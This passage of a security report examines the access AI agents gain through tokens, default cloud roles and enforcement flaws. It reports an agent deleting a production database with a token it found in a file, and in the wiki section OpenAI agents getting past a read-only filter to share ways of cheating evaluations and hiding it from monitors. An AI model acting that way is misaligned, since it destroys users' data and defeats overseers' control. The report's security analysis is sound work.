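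Railway then extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It announced on 1 May that volume deletions could be undone. Railway's *Backups* still contains the warning about wiping a volume, so a customer would be unwise to treat those backups as an independent copy.

### Was every token in effect root?

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning an administrator who can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that the token in the file had account-wide access, the broadest available. Railway's documentation supports part of what each of them says.

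| Railway credential | Where it works | Limit by operation |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in all workspaces | None described |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None described |
| Project token | One environment of one project | None described |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects that the user selects | Viewer, member or admin level |

Crane was mistaken about limiting tokens by environment. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only in one environment, so a staging token could not have touched production. Project tokens were not new either, as users had mentioned them in the forum thread *Railway CLI account-level API token support (for 1Password Shell Plugin)* about two years before the deletion.

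As far as operations go, Crane's complaint holds for every token that a customer creates in the dashboard. In *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token and was told that tokens inherit their user's access, so the customer would have to invite a second user with a weaker role. A later participant asked for read-only tokens specifically for work with AI agents. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat workspace tokens as equivalent to workspace admin access.

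OAuth is the exception, but Railway had offered it for only three months at the time of the deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0275* (2026) announced it on 30 January for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. The levels in Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* match the roles people have in a workspace or project, and no listed scope covers only domains. Railway also mentions "a few capability scopes" in its guide for agents, without naming them.

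A narrower token therefore probably would not have saved the database. Crane wanted to manage custom domains, which presumably belonged to the live service, so a project token for that job would have needed access to production. The documentation describes no way to let such a token change domains but not delete volumes. Unless `volumeDelete` rejects project tokens, the narrowest token that could do Crane's job could also have deleted the production database. Its narrower scope would have protected only PocketOS's other projects and environments.

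PocketOS and Railway therefore share responsibility for the token's excess access. PocketOS could have prevented access outside the production environment by choosing a project token, but apparently only Railway could have removed the power to delete volumes within that environment. PocketOS also made the mistake of leaving the token in a file that the agent could read.

Even the limits that did exist were easy to miss. Crane reports that the token creation process gave no warning of the token's reach, and Abdelwahab concedes that it did not make the right choice obvious. In the form that Railway now documents, selecting "No workspace" creates a token for every workspace, although the label could easily suggest the opposite. Narrow tokens can also fail in ways that lead people to use broad ones. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had tried a workspace token, and the advice that solved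 the problem was to use an account-wide token instead.

Railway's fixes made deletion reversible but did not make tokens much narrower. In December its documentation still described the three dashboard tokens as limited only by where in Railway they applied, not by which actions they allowed. For agents, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's remote MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser and selects projects, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and the fixed set doesn't restrict other tokens it finds on the machine, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent cannot go rogue there is too strong. For agents that work in a user's terminal, Railway's own guide recommends its command-line tool, and signing in to that tool stores a session on the machine.

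### The 99.8% of GitHub workflows

Broad tokens are also common when tokens are generated automatically. GitHub Actions runs workflows, which are automated jobs that build, test or publish code. GitHub generates a token for each job to use on the repository, and the token expires when the run ends. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,238 workflows had read and write access when, in their view, they should have had only read access.

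To find the workflows, they searched GH Archive, a public record of events on GitHub, for events that GitHub's own bot account had generated between 2019 and July 2021, since workflows act through that account. This gave them 326,410 repository names. After removing copies of other repositories and those without a workflow file, they downloaded and parsed every workflow in the remaining 213,854 repositories.

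At the time, every workflow could write to its repository by default, even one that ran only because somebody had commented on an issue. A developer could change this by adding a `permissions` field to the workflow file. Only 900 workflows (0.2%) had one, and 62% of those set it to read-only. The other 99.8% kept the default.

The figure is therefore an excellent measure of how rarely developers changed a default, but it is little evidence of what permissions the workflows needed. Koishybayev and colleagues did not work out which permissions each workflow needed. They reasoned that automated testing and deployment seldom have to change code. Their sampling weakens that argument, because they selected repositories where workflows had left a trace by acting on the repository, and some of those workflows must have needed write access to do so. They acknowledge that the sample omits repositories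 whose workflows leave no such trace.

A newer study, *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), found that 46.6% of jobs had too many permissions in 500 workflows from the most-starred repositories that use GitHub Actions. Because this figure counts jobs in popular projects rather than all kinds of workflow, the difference from 99.8% does not show how much practice has improved.

Their main concern is that developers cannot set separate permissions for each step in a job. Many steps run code by outside authors, and all the steps in a job share one token. In an example adapted from a real project, one step lists the files that a proposed change affects, and another posts comments on the change. Listing files requires only read access to proposed changes, but commenting requires write access, so the listing step gets write access too. It could use this access to approve the change. Attackers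 compromised the code for that listing step, `tj-actions/changed-files`, in March 2025 and made it print passwords and keys into log files. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

The steps in a job share secrets as well as the token. Koishybayev and colleagues found that GitHub wrote every secret a developer passed to a job into files on the machine that ran it. Any step could read these files, including steps the developer had given no secrets. In their data, 4,500 outside components received secrets directly, and 5,700 could read them through the files. GitHub told the researchers that this was intentional and that it planned to restrict the access later.

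### Keys that nobody replaces

A job's token on GitHub lasts only as long as the run, but many other credentials last for years. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracks the age of keys at thousands of organisations. All of them are customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, so they may manage their keys better or worse than other companies.

Among AWS users with at least one active access key, the share whose oldest key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts it rose from about 17% to about 29%. For apps registered with Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%.

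The share of keys that are old can rise without their number rising. If companies use temporary credentials for new projects and leave existing keys alone, the remaining keys will be older on average, even as their number falls. Datadog doesn't give the counts needed to confirm this, but it does find companies moving in that direction. The share that let people sign in to the AWS console only through a central login, without separate AWS passwords, grew from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026. New keys are still common, though, and 43% of AWS users had one less than a year old.

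Automated pipelines use both older stored keys and newer short-lived credentials. A GitHub workflow can prove its identity to a cloud provider and receive a credential that soon expires, so nobody needs to store a key. Datadog, which calls this keyless authentication, checked which methods organisations' workflows use to connect to each cloud.

| Cloud | Keyless only | Both | Long-lived keys only |
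|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The sum of the last two columns is the share of these organisations that still use long-lived keys: 46% with AWS, 78% with Google Cloud and 95% with Azure. An organisation that adopts the safer method but keeps its old keys is still exposed to the risk they pose.

Services that run AI models have introduced new long-lived keys. Nearly half of organisations that use Gemini through Google's cloud have long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% for the equivalent keys on Amazon Bedrock.

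### Why a stored token defeats a careful role

A provider evaluates the credential that comes with a request and knows nothing about any other credential the sender holds. Suppose a deployer gives an agent a role *r*, and the agent can also read a set of stored credentials *C*. If *A*(*x*) is what the provider allows to the holder of credential *x*, the agent's effective authority includes at least

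*A*(*r*) ∪ ⋃<sub>*c* ∈ *C*</sub> *A*(*c*)

Cutting *A*(*r*) to almost nothing doesn't change the rest of this union. Even an explicit deny in the role's policy applies only to requests made under that role. If the role allows only the two read-only operations in the earlier GitHub example, but the agent can read a file containing a classic token, the agent still has the token's roughly 1,200 permissions.

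The set *C* can also grow while the agent works. A stored key may open a password store containing more keys, some of which may give access to still others. To find the agent's full authority, a deployer has to add each newly readable credential to *C* and repeat the search until it finds no new ones.

*C* is often large on a developer's laptop, because an agent that runs commands as the developer can usually read the developer's configuration files, environment variables and saved login sessions. PocketOS meant its agent to work in staging, but the agent used a different credential for the deletion, so even a flawless staging role would not have prevented it. Using short-lived credentials, or having a separate program hold credentials for the agent, makes *C* smaller.

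Expiry dates help most with tokens like Crane's, which sit unused between occasional jobs. They do little if the token is still valid when the agent finds it, because the deletion took only nine seconds. Organisation-wide policies can limit what some stray keys can do, since an AWS service control policy restricts almost every user and role in the accounts it covers. But that policy applies only to AWS, so a company that also uses Railway and GitHub has to find and limit its tokens for each of those services separately.

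## What do providers' defaults give an agent, and who is expected to narrow them?

Crane had at least created the Railway token that his agent found, but many other agents hold permissions that nobody at the deployer's company chose. An agent needs an identity to use a cloud service, and if the deployer doesn't supply one, the provider or one of its tools often will.

On AWS, the default may be a role that a deployment tool generates. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore creates a role whenever a developer configures an agent without naming one. On Google Cloud, the default may be a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work with the customer's resources. (A service agent is not an AI agent, though an AI agent may run under one.) On Microsoft Azure, new AI resources come with keys that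 already work. These defaults let the deployer skip a step at which they might have considered what the agent can reach.

### The roles that AWS's toolkit generated

Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the roles that the AgentCore toolkit generated. One command set up a place for the agent to run, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image (the package that holds its code and files) and a role. The role's permissions extended well beyond these resources because its policy used wildcards where it could have named the specific resources.

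| Kind of resource | What the generated role allowed |
|---|---|
| Memory stores | Reading and changing the memory of any agent in the account |
| Container images | Downloading any image in the account, including those of unrelated software |
| Code interpreters | Starting and using any interpreter in the account |
| Other agents | Invoking any agent in the account |

An agent can use some of these permissions to gain others. A code interpreter is a sandbox where an agent runs code, and it has its own role. An agent allowed to use every interpreter can therefore use the permissions of the most powerful one, and it may also gain permissions by invoking a more privileged agent. Reading another agent's memory also requires that memory's identifier, but this requirement added little protection, since Unit 42 found an identifier in a container image that the same role could download.

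Unit 42 calls this "Agent God Mode", which is an exaggeration. The wildcards it describes cover AgentCore resources and container images. An agent with this role could reach a customer's database only if an interpreter, another agent or a password left in an image gave it a way in. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that look for over-privileged agents. But AWS did not dispute what the roles granted. It told Unit 42 that the roles do not follow the principle of least privilege, under which an identity has only the permissions its work requires, and "should never be used in a production system".

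Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025 and published its findings on 8 April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. Between those dates, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing. Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles themselves.

AWS has since replaced the toolkit with the AgentCore CLI for new projects. In June, AWS still warned that the policies this tool creates were broad, to allow "rapid prototyping", and unsuitable for production. In early December, the sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* included no access to memory stores, code interpreters or other agents, but it still let an agent download every container image in the account. The sample is for customers who write their own role, so it doesn't show whether the roles that AWS's tools generate have become narrower.

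### The account behind Google's agents

Unit 42's *Double Agents* tested Google's platform for running agents, then called Vertex AI Agent Engine. An agent the researchers deployed there could obtain the credentials of the service agent it ran under. With those credentials, it could list and read the contents of every storage bucket in the customer's project, the unit Google Cloud uses to group resources. If a company built an agent to answer questions about its products and kept payroll files in the same project, the agent could have read those files too.

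Unit 42 also used the credentials to download restricted container images that belong to Google and form the core of the service, but Google confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images.

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, examined in *Double Agent* who could come to use service agents in this way. They found that anyone with permission to update an agent could make it run their own code and so gain the service agent's access, including to other users' chat sessions, agents' memories and the storage buckets. They also found that in Ray on Vertex AI, a service for large computing jobs, someone with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could get full control of a cluster's main machine. Through the service agent attached to that machine, the viewer could then read and write data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's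 data warehouse.

Google answered that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. The answer is reasonable for the first finding, because a person who can rewrite a program can normally use whatever access the program has. It is much less convincing for the second. Even if the permissions were enforced as Google intended, few administrators would expect a role called Viewer to let its holder change data.

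On Google Cloud, a request made with a service agent's token succeeds only if both the account's role and the token's OAuth scopes allow it, and in these cases sometimes only one of the two blocked access. Agent Engine's tokens had scopes that covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. Only the service agent's lack of the necessary role permissions stopped it from reading people's email. In the Ray case, the role included permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but the scopes blocked it. An administrator who later widened the role in the Agent Engine case, or a Google engineer who widened the scopes in the Ray case, could remove the last limit without realising it.

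### Have these defaults changed?

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account. The Chinese version of Google Cloud's access-control guide, *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, had already explained in May 2025 that service agents might have read access to all the storage and BigQuery data in a project.

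The advice to bring one's own account matters more than the new wording because customers once could not follow it. According to a reply in *Credential error during agent builder deployment*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, customers could not choose a different account for Agent Engine. At that time, only Google could have narrowed the agent's access. Once customers could supply a narrower account, they shared responsibility with Google for any excess access.

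In August, Google Cloud's *Service agents* still listed the same service agent as having a role on the whole project by default, though Google may have removed permissions from that role in the meantime. Google has also introduced a narrower alternative that gives each agent its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, such an agent can by default use models and access its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google Cloud adds that agents do not share these identities by default, and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. Access tokens are tied to the agent's certificate, which makes a stolen token much harder to use elsewhere.

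AWS has also extended broad default roles to services beyond AgentCore. On 12 August, AWS (2026) launched role manager, which creates a role, or reuses a suitable existing one, when a customer sets up a supported service in the web console. For a Lambda function, the role gets the PowerUserAccess policy, which gives general access to AWS services but doesn't allow managing IAM, the organisation or the account's settings. A function that hosts an agent therefore can't directly grant itself more permissions, but it may already be able to read and delete data across the account.

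AWS says on its security blog that it cannot know in advance which services a customer's code will call. It recommends that customers start with a broad role and narrow it before production, using a tool that examines which permissions the role has used. AWS tells customers that most of the roles are "over-permissive by default" so that newcomers do not run into IAM problems.

For most accounts, role manager is off unless the customer enables it. But AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager* says it is on by default for accounts created through AWS's new, simplified sign-up, and that customers cannot turn it off until they activate the account's advanced features. These customers probably know the least about IAM, and AWS promotes role manager as requiring no IAM experience.

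AWS also promises in the guide that a template for a defined task grants only what the task needs. It does not seem to have managed this everywhere. Its blog post uses EventBridge, which passes events from one program to another, as an example of a task whose permissions AWS has already worked out. But in late August, AWS's *Overview of role templates* listed the power-user template for EventBridge, Lambda and three other services. The list had no template for AgentCore. By December, AWS had documented that AgentCore also attaches a role automatically where role manager is on, but the documentation did not give the role's permissions.

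### How many deployers change what they are given?

Telling customers to narrow a default works only if they do it. A new resource in Foundry, Microsoft Azure's platform for AI models, comes with long-lived keys, and Datadog found that 97% of Azure organisations keep this default. That is close to the 99.8% of GitHub workflows that kept the default token permissions, though the GitHub figure counts workflows rather than organisations.

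Datadog found that only 17% of organisations use the equivalent keys on Amazon Bedrock, where customers have to opt in to them. The default may not explain the whole difference of 80 percentage points, because the Azure figure counts organisations where keys exist, while the Bedrock figure counts those that use them. Many Azure customers may never use the keys they have, but an unused key still matters for containment if an agent can read it.

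Providers can also narrow a default themselves, and AWS has done so. The security company Aqua found that several AWS services created default roles with too much access. The default role for SageMaker, a model-building service, had full access to S3, so a malicious model could use it to tamper with files that other AWS services relied on. According to SecurityBuzz's *AWS Defaults Could Lead to Service Takeover*, AWS reduced the permissions of its default roles and emailed affected customers about what they needed to do. The emails suggest that customers still had to deal with some existing roles themselves. SecurityBuzz doesn't report how many accounts had over-privileged roles before or after the change.

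Changing a default often doesn't change existing resources. If a toolkit has written a policy into a customer's role, the customer owns that copy, and an improved version of the toolkit won't necessarily correct it. A company may therefore have several versions of a default role in the same account, some from before a provider's fix. AWS designed its role templates to work this way. It updates a template by publishing a new version and never alters an old one.

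### When the provider edits the policy

Managed policies are written and maintained by the provider, and customers attach them to their own users and roles. AWS explains that customers cannot edit these policies, and that when AWS changes one, the change applies to every identity that has it. AWS is most likely to make such a change when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one. An agent's permissions can therefore grow without any change to the deployer's own configuration files.

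AWS made such a change by mistake in December 2021, to the policy for the role that its support systems use in customers' accounts. Those systems are supposed to see information about a customer's resources, such as settings, but not read the data inside. The edit added `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read files in S3. According to AWS (2021), the permission was present from 23:48 UTC on 21 December until AWS removed it at 08:23 the next morning, just over eight and a half hours later.

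AWS says nobody used the permission and nobody could have, because only a small set of support systems can take on the role and those systems have no function for opening files in S3. If so, the change expanded the role's granted authority without expanding its effective authority. Customers could check part of this, since AWS publishes changes to managed policies and can log access to files in S3, but only those who had already turned on that logging would have a record of access. AWS also promised further safeguards against accidentally adding access to data.

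The same mistake in a policy attached to an AI agent could have been more serious. AWS's support systems could not use the new permission because their software had no way to read files. An agent that can run commands does not have this limit, and may discover a new permission by trying an operation that used to fail.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that customers find changes to managed policies hard to track. Deliberate changes can be just as hard to follow. AWS added 145 permissions to the same support policy on 8 December 2025 and another 105 on 29 January 2026. A customer reviewing that one policy would have had 250 new permissions to check in less than eight weeks.

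Role manager's templates never change once published, but its power-user template attaches a managed policy, which AWS can change at any time. A deployer can avoid these changes by copying the managed policy into their own policy, but then has to add new permissions by hand. A deployer can also keep the managed policy and use a permissions boundary to block added permissions that the agent doesn't need.

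### Who should do the narrowing?

The case for leaving deployers to narrow the defaults is that they know what their software needs, whereas AWS cannot tell whether a Lambda function should read a customer list. Defaults that are too narrow can also lead to overly broad access, because developers who keep running into refusals may give up and write a wildcard permission. Google takes a similar position for both people's accounts and agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* says that its ready-made roles often contain more permissions than necessary and recommends that customers write custom ones.

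This argument is sound for a customer's own code, but it does not justify the AgentCore roles. The toolkit created the agent's memory store and image repository in the same run as the role, so it could have named both in the policy. AWS instead advises customers, in the toolkit's documentation, to replace the wildcard for container images with the name of the agent's repository before production. A deployer might reasonably want one agent to read another's memory, but that is unusual enough to leave the permission for the deployer to add.

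Google's agent identities show that a narrower default can work. An agent starts with access to its own resources, and the deployer grants anything further. The deployer still has to decide what the task requires, but an oversight leads to a refused request rather than excess access that nobody notices. Few customers change their settings, so this difference probably matters more than any warning in the documentation.

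Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define least privilege for an agent as the minimum access its current task requires, adjusted as the task changes. Their report is the companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They propose the following division of duties.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Limit permissions to the current task, rule out some actions altogether, and check access before a tool runs |
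| Deployers | Adapt the limits to where the agent works, require fresh approval for actions outside them, and keep the agent from having too much access to its host machine |
| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network |

Whoever controls the product people use should enforce the isolation. If that isn't the agent's developer, the duty falls to the deployer and the cloud platform.

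The list of duties for cloud platforms seriously omits the roles they hand out by default. A platform could perfectly isolate an agent's files and network and still give it a role that can read every bucket in the project. The omission matters less if AWS counts as an agent developer when its toolkit writes an agent's role, since developers have a duty to limit permissions to the task. Bengio and colleagues also want any increase in an agent's access to require explicit authorisation, instead of coming from broad permissions assigned at deployment. AWS's advice to start broad and narrow later is hard to reconcile with that. But as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation, so AWS has no obligation to follow their version of it.

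Central administrators at a large company can choose some of the defaults for their own developers. AWS lets them use a service control policy to decide whether the company's accounts may enable role manager. Datadog points to a similar setting in Google Cloud that stops people from creating keys for service accounts. These settings work best when a company adopts them early. Turning off role manager doesn't remove the roles it has already created or change their permissions, so somebody still has to find and narrow them.

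## What if the provider enforces something other than the policy says?

A deployer who has narrowed every role, token and default still depends on the provider's software to refuse what the policies forbid. Reading the policies is only one part of that job. Let *P* stand for the policies the provider has on file, and *q* for its description of a request: who sent it, which operation they want and on which resource. The authorisation engine, the program that evaluates policies, then computes

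decision = *E*(*P*, *q*)

Even if *E* never makes a mistake, the provider can let a forbidden request through. The description *q* may name the wrong person, or a bucket that belongs to a stranger. The engine may be using an old copy of *P*. A service may act without calling the engine, or an operation may do more than its name suggests.

### Tokens that Microsoft should have refused

Microsoft's Entra ID holds the accounts and roles of organisations that use Microsoft 365 and Azure. Each organisation has a tenant, a separate directory in which it decides who may do what. A Global Administrator controls everything in a tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how a security researcher found in July 2025 that a token from his own test tenant let him act as a Global Administrator in almost any other organisation's tenant.

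The flaw involved Actor tokens, undocumented tokens that Microsoft's services used internally to act for users. The old Azure AD Graph API didn't properly check which tenant these tokens came from, so it accepted genuine tokens from the wrong organisation.

Customers could not have prevented this with better policies. According to The Stack, Actor tokens were not subject to Conditional Access, the rules a customer can use to require, for example, a second proof of identity at sign-in. An intruder with a Global Administrator's powers could also have created new identities and given them any permission, including those the organisation had withheld from its agents. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. A customer's strict sign-in rules, small number of administrators and narrow account for its agent all depended on the same check.

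Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report and then stopped applications from requesting Actor tokens for the old interface. It told Mollema that it had found no sign of abuse. Reading a directory through the old interface left no record for the customer, but changing something in it normally did. SecurityWeek therefore slightly overstates the problem when it writes that an intruder could have compromised a tenant without leaving any trace.

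Two years earlier, hackers linked to the Chinese government had got past Microsoft's checks with forged tokens. A provider signs its tokens with a secret key, and its services accept a token if the signature is valid. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft's email service for organisations should have rejected tokens signed with that key, but a fault in its checks let them through. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people, including senior US officials, at 22 organisations.

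The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined serious incidents, called the intrusion "preventable" and blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" in a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). One error was that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to an outage, so a seven-year-old key still worked in 2023. Customers who keep old access keys because replacing them might break something make the same choice on a smaller scale. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

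A customer, the State Department, noticed the intrusion through an alert it had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert needed detailed logs, which the department paid for and many organisations on cheaper plans did not have. The department's access policies could not stop a forged token, but its monitoring ended the intrusion.

### A bucket with the right name and the wrong owner

The AgentCore starter toolkit, which generated the broad roles that Unit 42 examined, also had a flaw in how it built agents. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), versions before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned an S3 bucket used in the build, so an outsider could insert code into the build and have it run in the customer's AgentCore environment.

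AWS customers have traditionally shared one set of bucket names, so any customer can take an unused name. NIST's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) classifies the toolkit's weaknesses as unverified ownership and predictable identifiers. Together, these weaknesses suggest that an outsider could predict which bucket name the toolkit would use and own that bucket first.

This problem may not be visible in a policy, because policies usually name a bucket without naming the account that owns it. For example, a policy that allows an agent to read `arn:aws:s3:::team-reports/*` covers the files in whichever bucket is named `team-reports`. If the company deleted its bucket and a stranger created a new one with that name, the policy would still look correct. To prevent this, AWS lets a policy include a condition on the account that owns the resource. A program can also state which account it expects to own a bucket,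 and S3 will refuse the request if someone else owns it.

The flaw affected customers who built with an old version after 24 September 2025, and AWS published its bulletin on 16 March 2026. Microsoft could fix Entra ID for everybody at once because it runs the only copy. But the toolkit runs on customers' machines, so they had to upgrade it themselves, and some probably haven't. The code an outsider inserted would presumably run with the agent's role, so the flaw would be worse for customers who had kept the toolkit's default permissions.

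### How long does a revoked credential keep working?

A deployer who sees an agent misbehave may revoke its access. The provider's console may show the change immediately while the servers that check requests are still using the old policies. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* measured this delay on AWS at about four seconds. *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* reports an independent test with a consistent result, in which a user's credential still worked three seconds after a deny-all policy was attached to that user.

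The delay occurs because IAM runs on servers in many places, and a policy change takes time to reach them all. AWS documents this as a known property of the system, called eventual consistency. If every request had to wait until all copies of the policy agreed, a fault in one place could hold up customers everywhere.

An employee can do little in four seconds, but an agent that sends ten requests a second could send another 40 after the deployer revokes its access. In the PocketOS case, a single request deleted the production database, so revocation would have had to reach Railway's servers before that request did.

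Deployers should also allow for the delay when they start an agent. If a program writes a narrow policy for each new task and launches the agent immediately, AWS may still apply the previous task's policy for the first few seconds. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* tells customers to verify that a change has propagated before production work depends on it, and to keep such changes out of critical code paths. This makes IAM awkward to use for permissions that change with each task, which many least-privilege proposals require. It is safer to create the narrow role well in advance, or to pass a session policy when requesting the agent's credentials, because a session policy applies from the start of the session.

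Short-lived credentials do not avoid the delay either. AWS has no command to cancel one temporary session. To end a role's sessions early, a customer adds a policy that denies requests from sessions issued before a certain time, and that policy also takes time to spread. During a serious outage the wait could be much longer. AWS warns that if one of its regions is cut off from the others, customers there might not be able to change permissions, and credentials might not reflect recent changes.

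Deleted Google API keys take far longer to stop working. Leon, of the security company Aikido, deleted keys and then sent three to five requests a second until Google had rejected every request for several minutes. The longest any key kept working was about 23 minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* gives the median over ten trials as about 16 minutes, roughly 240 times the delay on AWS. During this time the console no longer lists the key, so its owner cannot tell whether it still works. Some of Google's servers reject a deleted key within seconds, but a program that keeps trying will eventually reach one that still accepts it.

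Ten trials over two days and a spot check some weeks later are enough to show that the delay is real, but not how long it can last. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". That decision is hard to defend for keys that can give access to a customer's uploaded files and stored Gemini conversations, especially when Google tells customers in the console that deletion is immediate.

### When a request to read can write

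OpenAI limited some of its agents to reading the web during evaluations, but the agents used read requests to edit a wiki. Each web request has a method, such as GET, which asks for a page, or POST, which usually submits something, such as a form. A filter that allows only GET requests therefore appears to make the connection read-only. But as Willison explains, the software behind DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, accepted edits through GET requests. The agents discovered this and turned the wiki into a message board.

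The agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May 2026, according to Willison's timeline, and a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a burst of activity at the start of July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that outside researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, which used the pages to share ways to cheat on their evaluation tasks and hide this from human monitors.

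On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It called the incident misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when. Willison, not OpenAI, explained how the edits were possible.

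The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that it is essentially read-only and a client that sends a GET request neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. The standard makes the site's owner responsible for keeping this true. It gives the example of web-based editing software, where a web address may contain an instruction such as "delete this page". The owner must disable that instruction for GET requests, because search engines and other automatic programs follow every link they find and could otherwise delete pages by accident.

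However, nothing in the protocol makes a site comply. The wiki's policy was to let anyone edit, and it enforced that policy correctly. The limit that failed was OpenAI's, which depended on thousands of unrelated site owners complying. Most of them had no idea that anyone was relying on them to contain an AI agent.

Major providers also have interfaces where a GET request can change data. According to AWS's documentation, the IAM query interface supports GET for all actions, including deleting users. A filter that allowed only GET would not stop an agent with suitable credentials from deleting a user this way. Even when a site follows the HTTP standard, the address in a GET request can carry information out of the deployer's network. A deployer who wants an agent only to read has to know what each permitted operation does at its destination.

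### How many such flaws are there?

Nobody outside the providers knows how often their enforcement fails. Public databases list individual flaws, but none covers all flaws or consistently records how long each one lasted.

The best-known catalog of vulnerabilities is the CVE list, which gives each entry a public identifier such as CVE-2025-55241. It was developed for software that customers install and patch, so for years cloud flaws that left customers nothing to patch often received no identifier. In June 2024, Microsoft began issuing identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act, and Google Cloud announced a similar change that November. The entry for the Entra flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity of 10 and a tag for services that only the vendor runs. Searching for that tag would miss older cases and many less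 severe ones, and an increase in tagged entries since 2024 could come entirely from the new disclosure policies.

The Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database tries to fill this gap by including provider flaws that have no CVE. The volunteers who maintain it depend on what researchers and providers publish. Its Entra entry gives the discoverer and disclosure date, but leaves blank the fields for how long attackers could have exploited the flaw and whether anyone did.

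Because of these blanks, a deployer can't calculate its exposure from the number of entries. A flaw that existed for three days and one that existed for three years each count once. Microsoft repaired Entra ID within days of the report, but that is little evidence of how long the flaw had existed before Mollema found it.

Any count is also a lower bound, because a provider that finds a flaw itself may fix it without telling anyone. Other flaws are missing because the provider doesn't consider them flaws. Google, for example, described XM Cyber's findings on Vertex AI as intended behaviour and declined to fix the delay with deleted keys. The wiki incident doesn't fit these databases, since the wiki was not a cloud provider and OpenAI's filter was an internal control. It became public through press reports more than two months after the edits ended. OpenAI has since published a voluntary scheme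 for such disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with its first six reports.

Even published flaws can get less attention than they deserve. Microsoft's notice about the Entra ID vulnerability said that it "requires no customer action to resolve", which SecurityWeek argues disguised how serious it was. Customers had nothing to repair, but they could usefully have reviewed their audit logs, as sapirxfed's entry recommends, and few would do so after reading a notice like that.

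Because data are missing, the risk could be lower or higher than it appears. A lower bound on the number of flaws is not a lower bound on the harm, because providers and researchers may find most flaws before any attacker does. Excess permissions are easier to find than enforcement flaws. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found them in hundreds of applications in one study, whereas a single enforcement flaw like Mollema's made headlines. For a typical agent, an overly broad grant is probably much more likely than an enforcement flaw, though no one has published the ratio.

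### What AWS has proved

There is good evidence that one part of enforcement, the evaluation of policies, can be extremely reliable. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (2025) describes how AWS spent four years replacing the engine that evaluates its policies, which its services call a billion times a second. The developers wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language whose checker accepts code only if it can prove that the code meets the programmer's specification for every possible input. The specification might require, for example, that the engine never allow a request that matches an explicit deny. Ordinary tests can show this only for the requests they include.

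The proof shows that the engine matches its specification, so the proof's value depends on what the specification contains. AWS wanted the new engine to behave exactly as the old one did, because customers had written their policies around that behaviour. If the old engine handled an unusual combination of policies in a surprising way, a faithful replacement would too.

Nobody had written the old engine with proofs in mind, so no proof could establish that the specification matched it. The developers relied on testing instead. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, they compared the new engine's behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from production before deploying it. At a billion calls a second, AWS makes that many decisions in about eleven and a half days. The comparison also tested the translation from Dafny into Java, the language the engine runs in.

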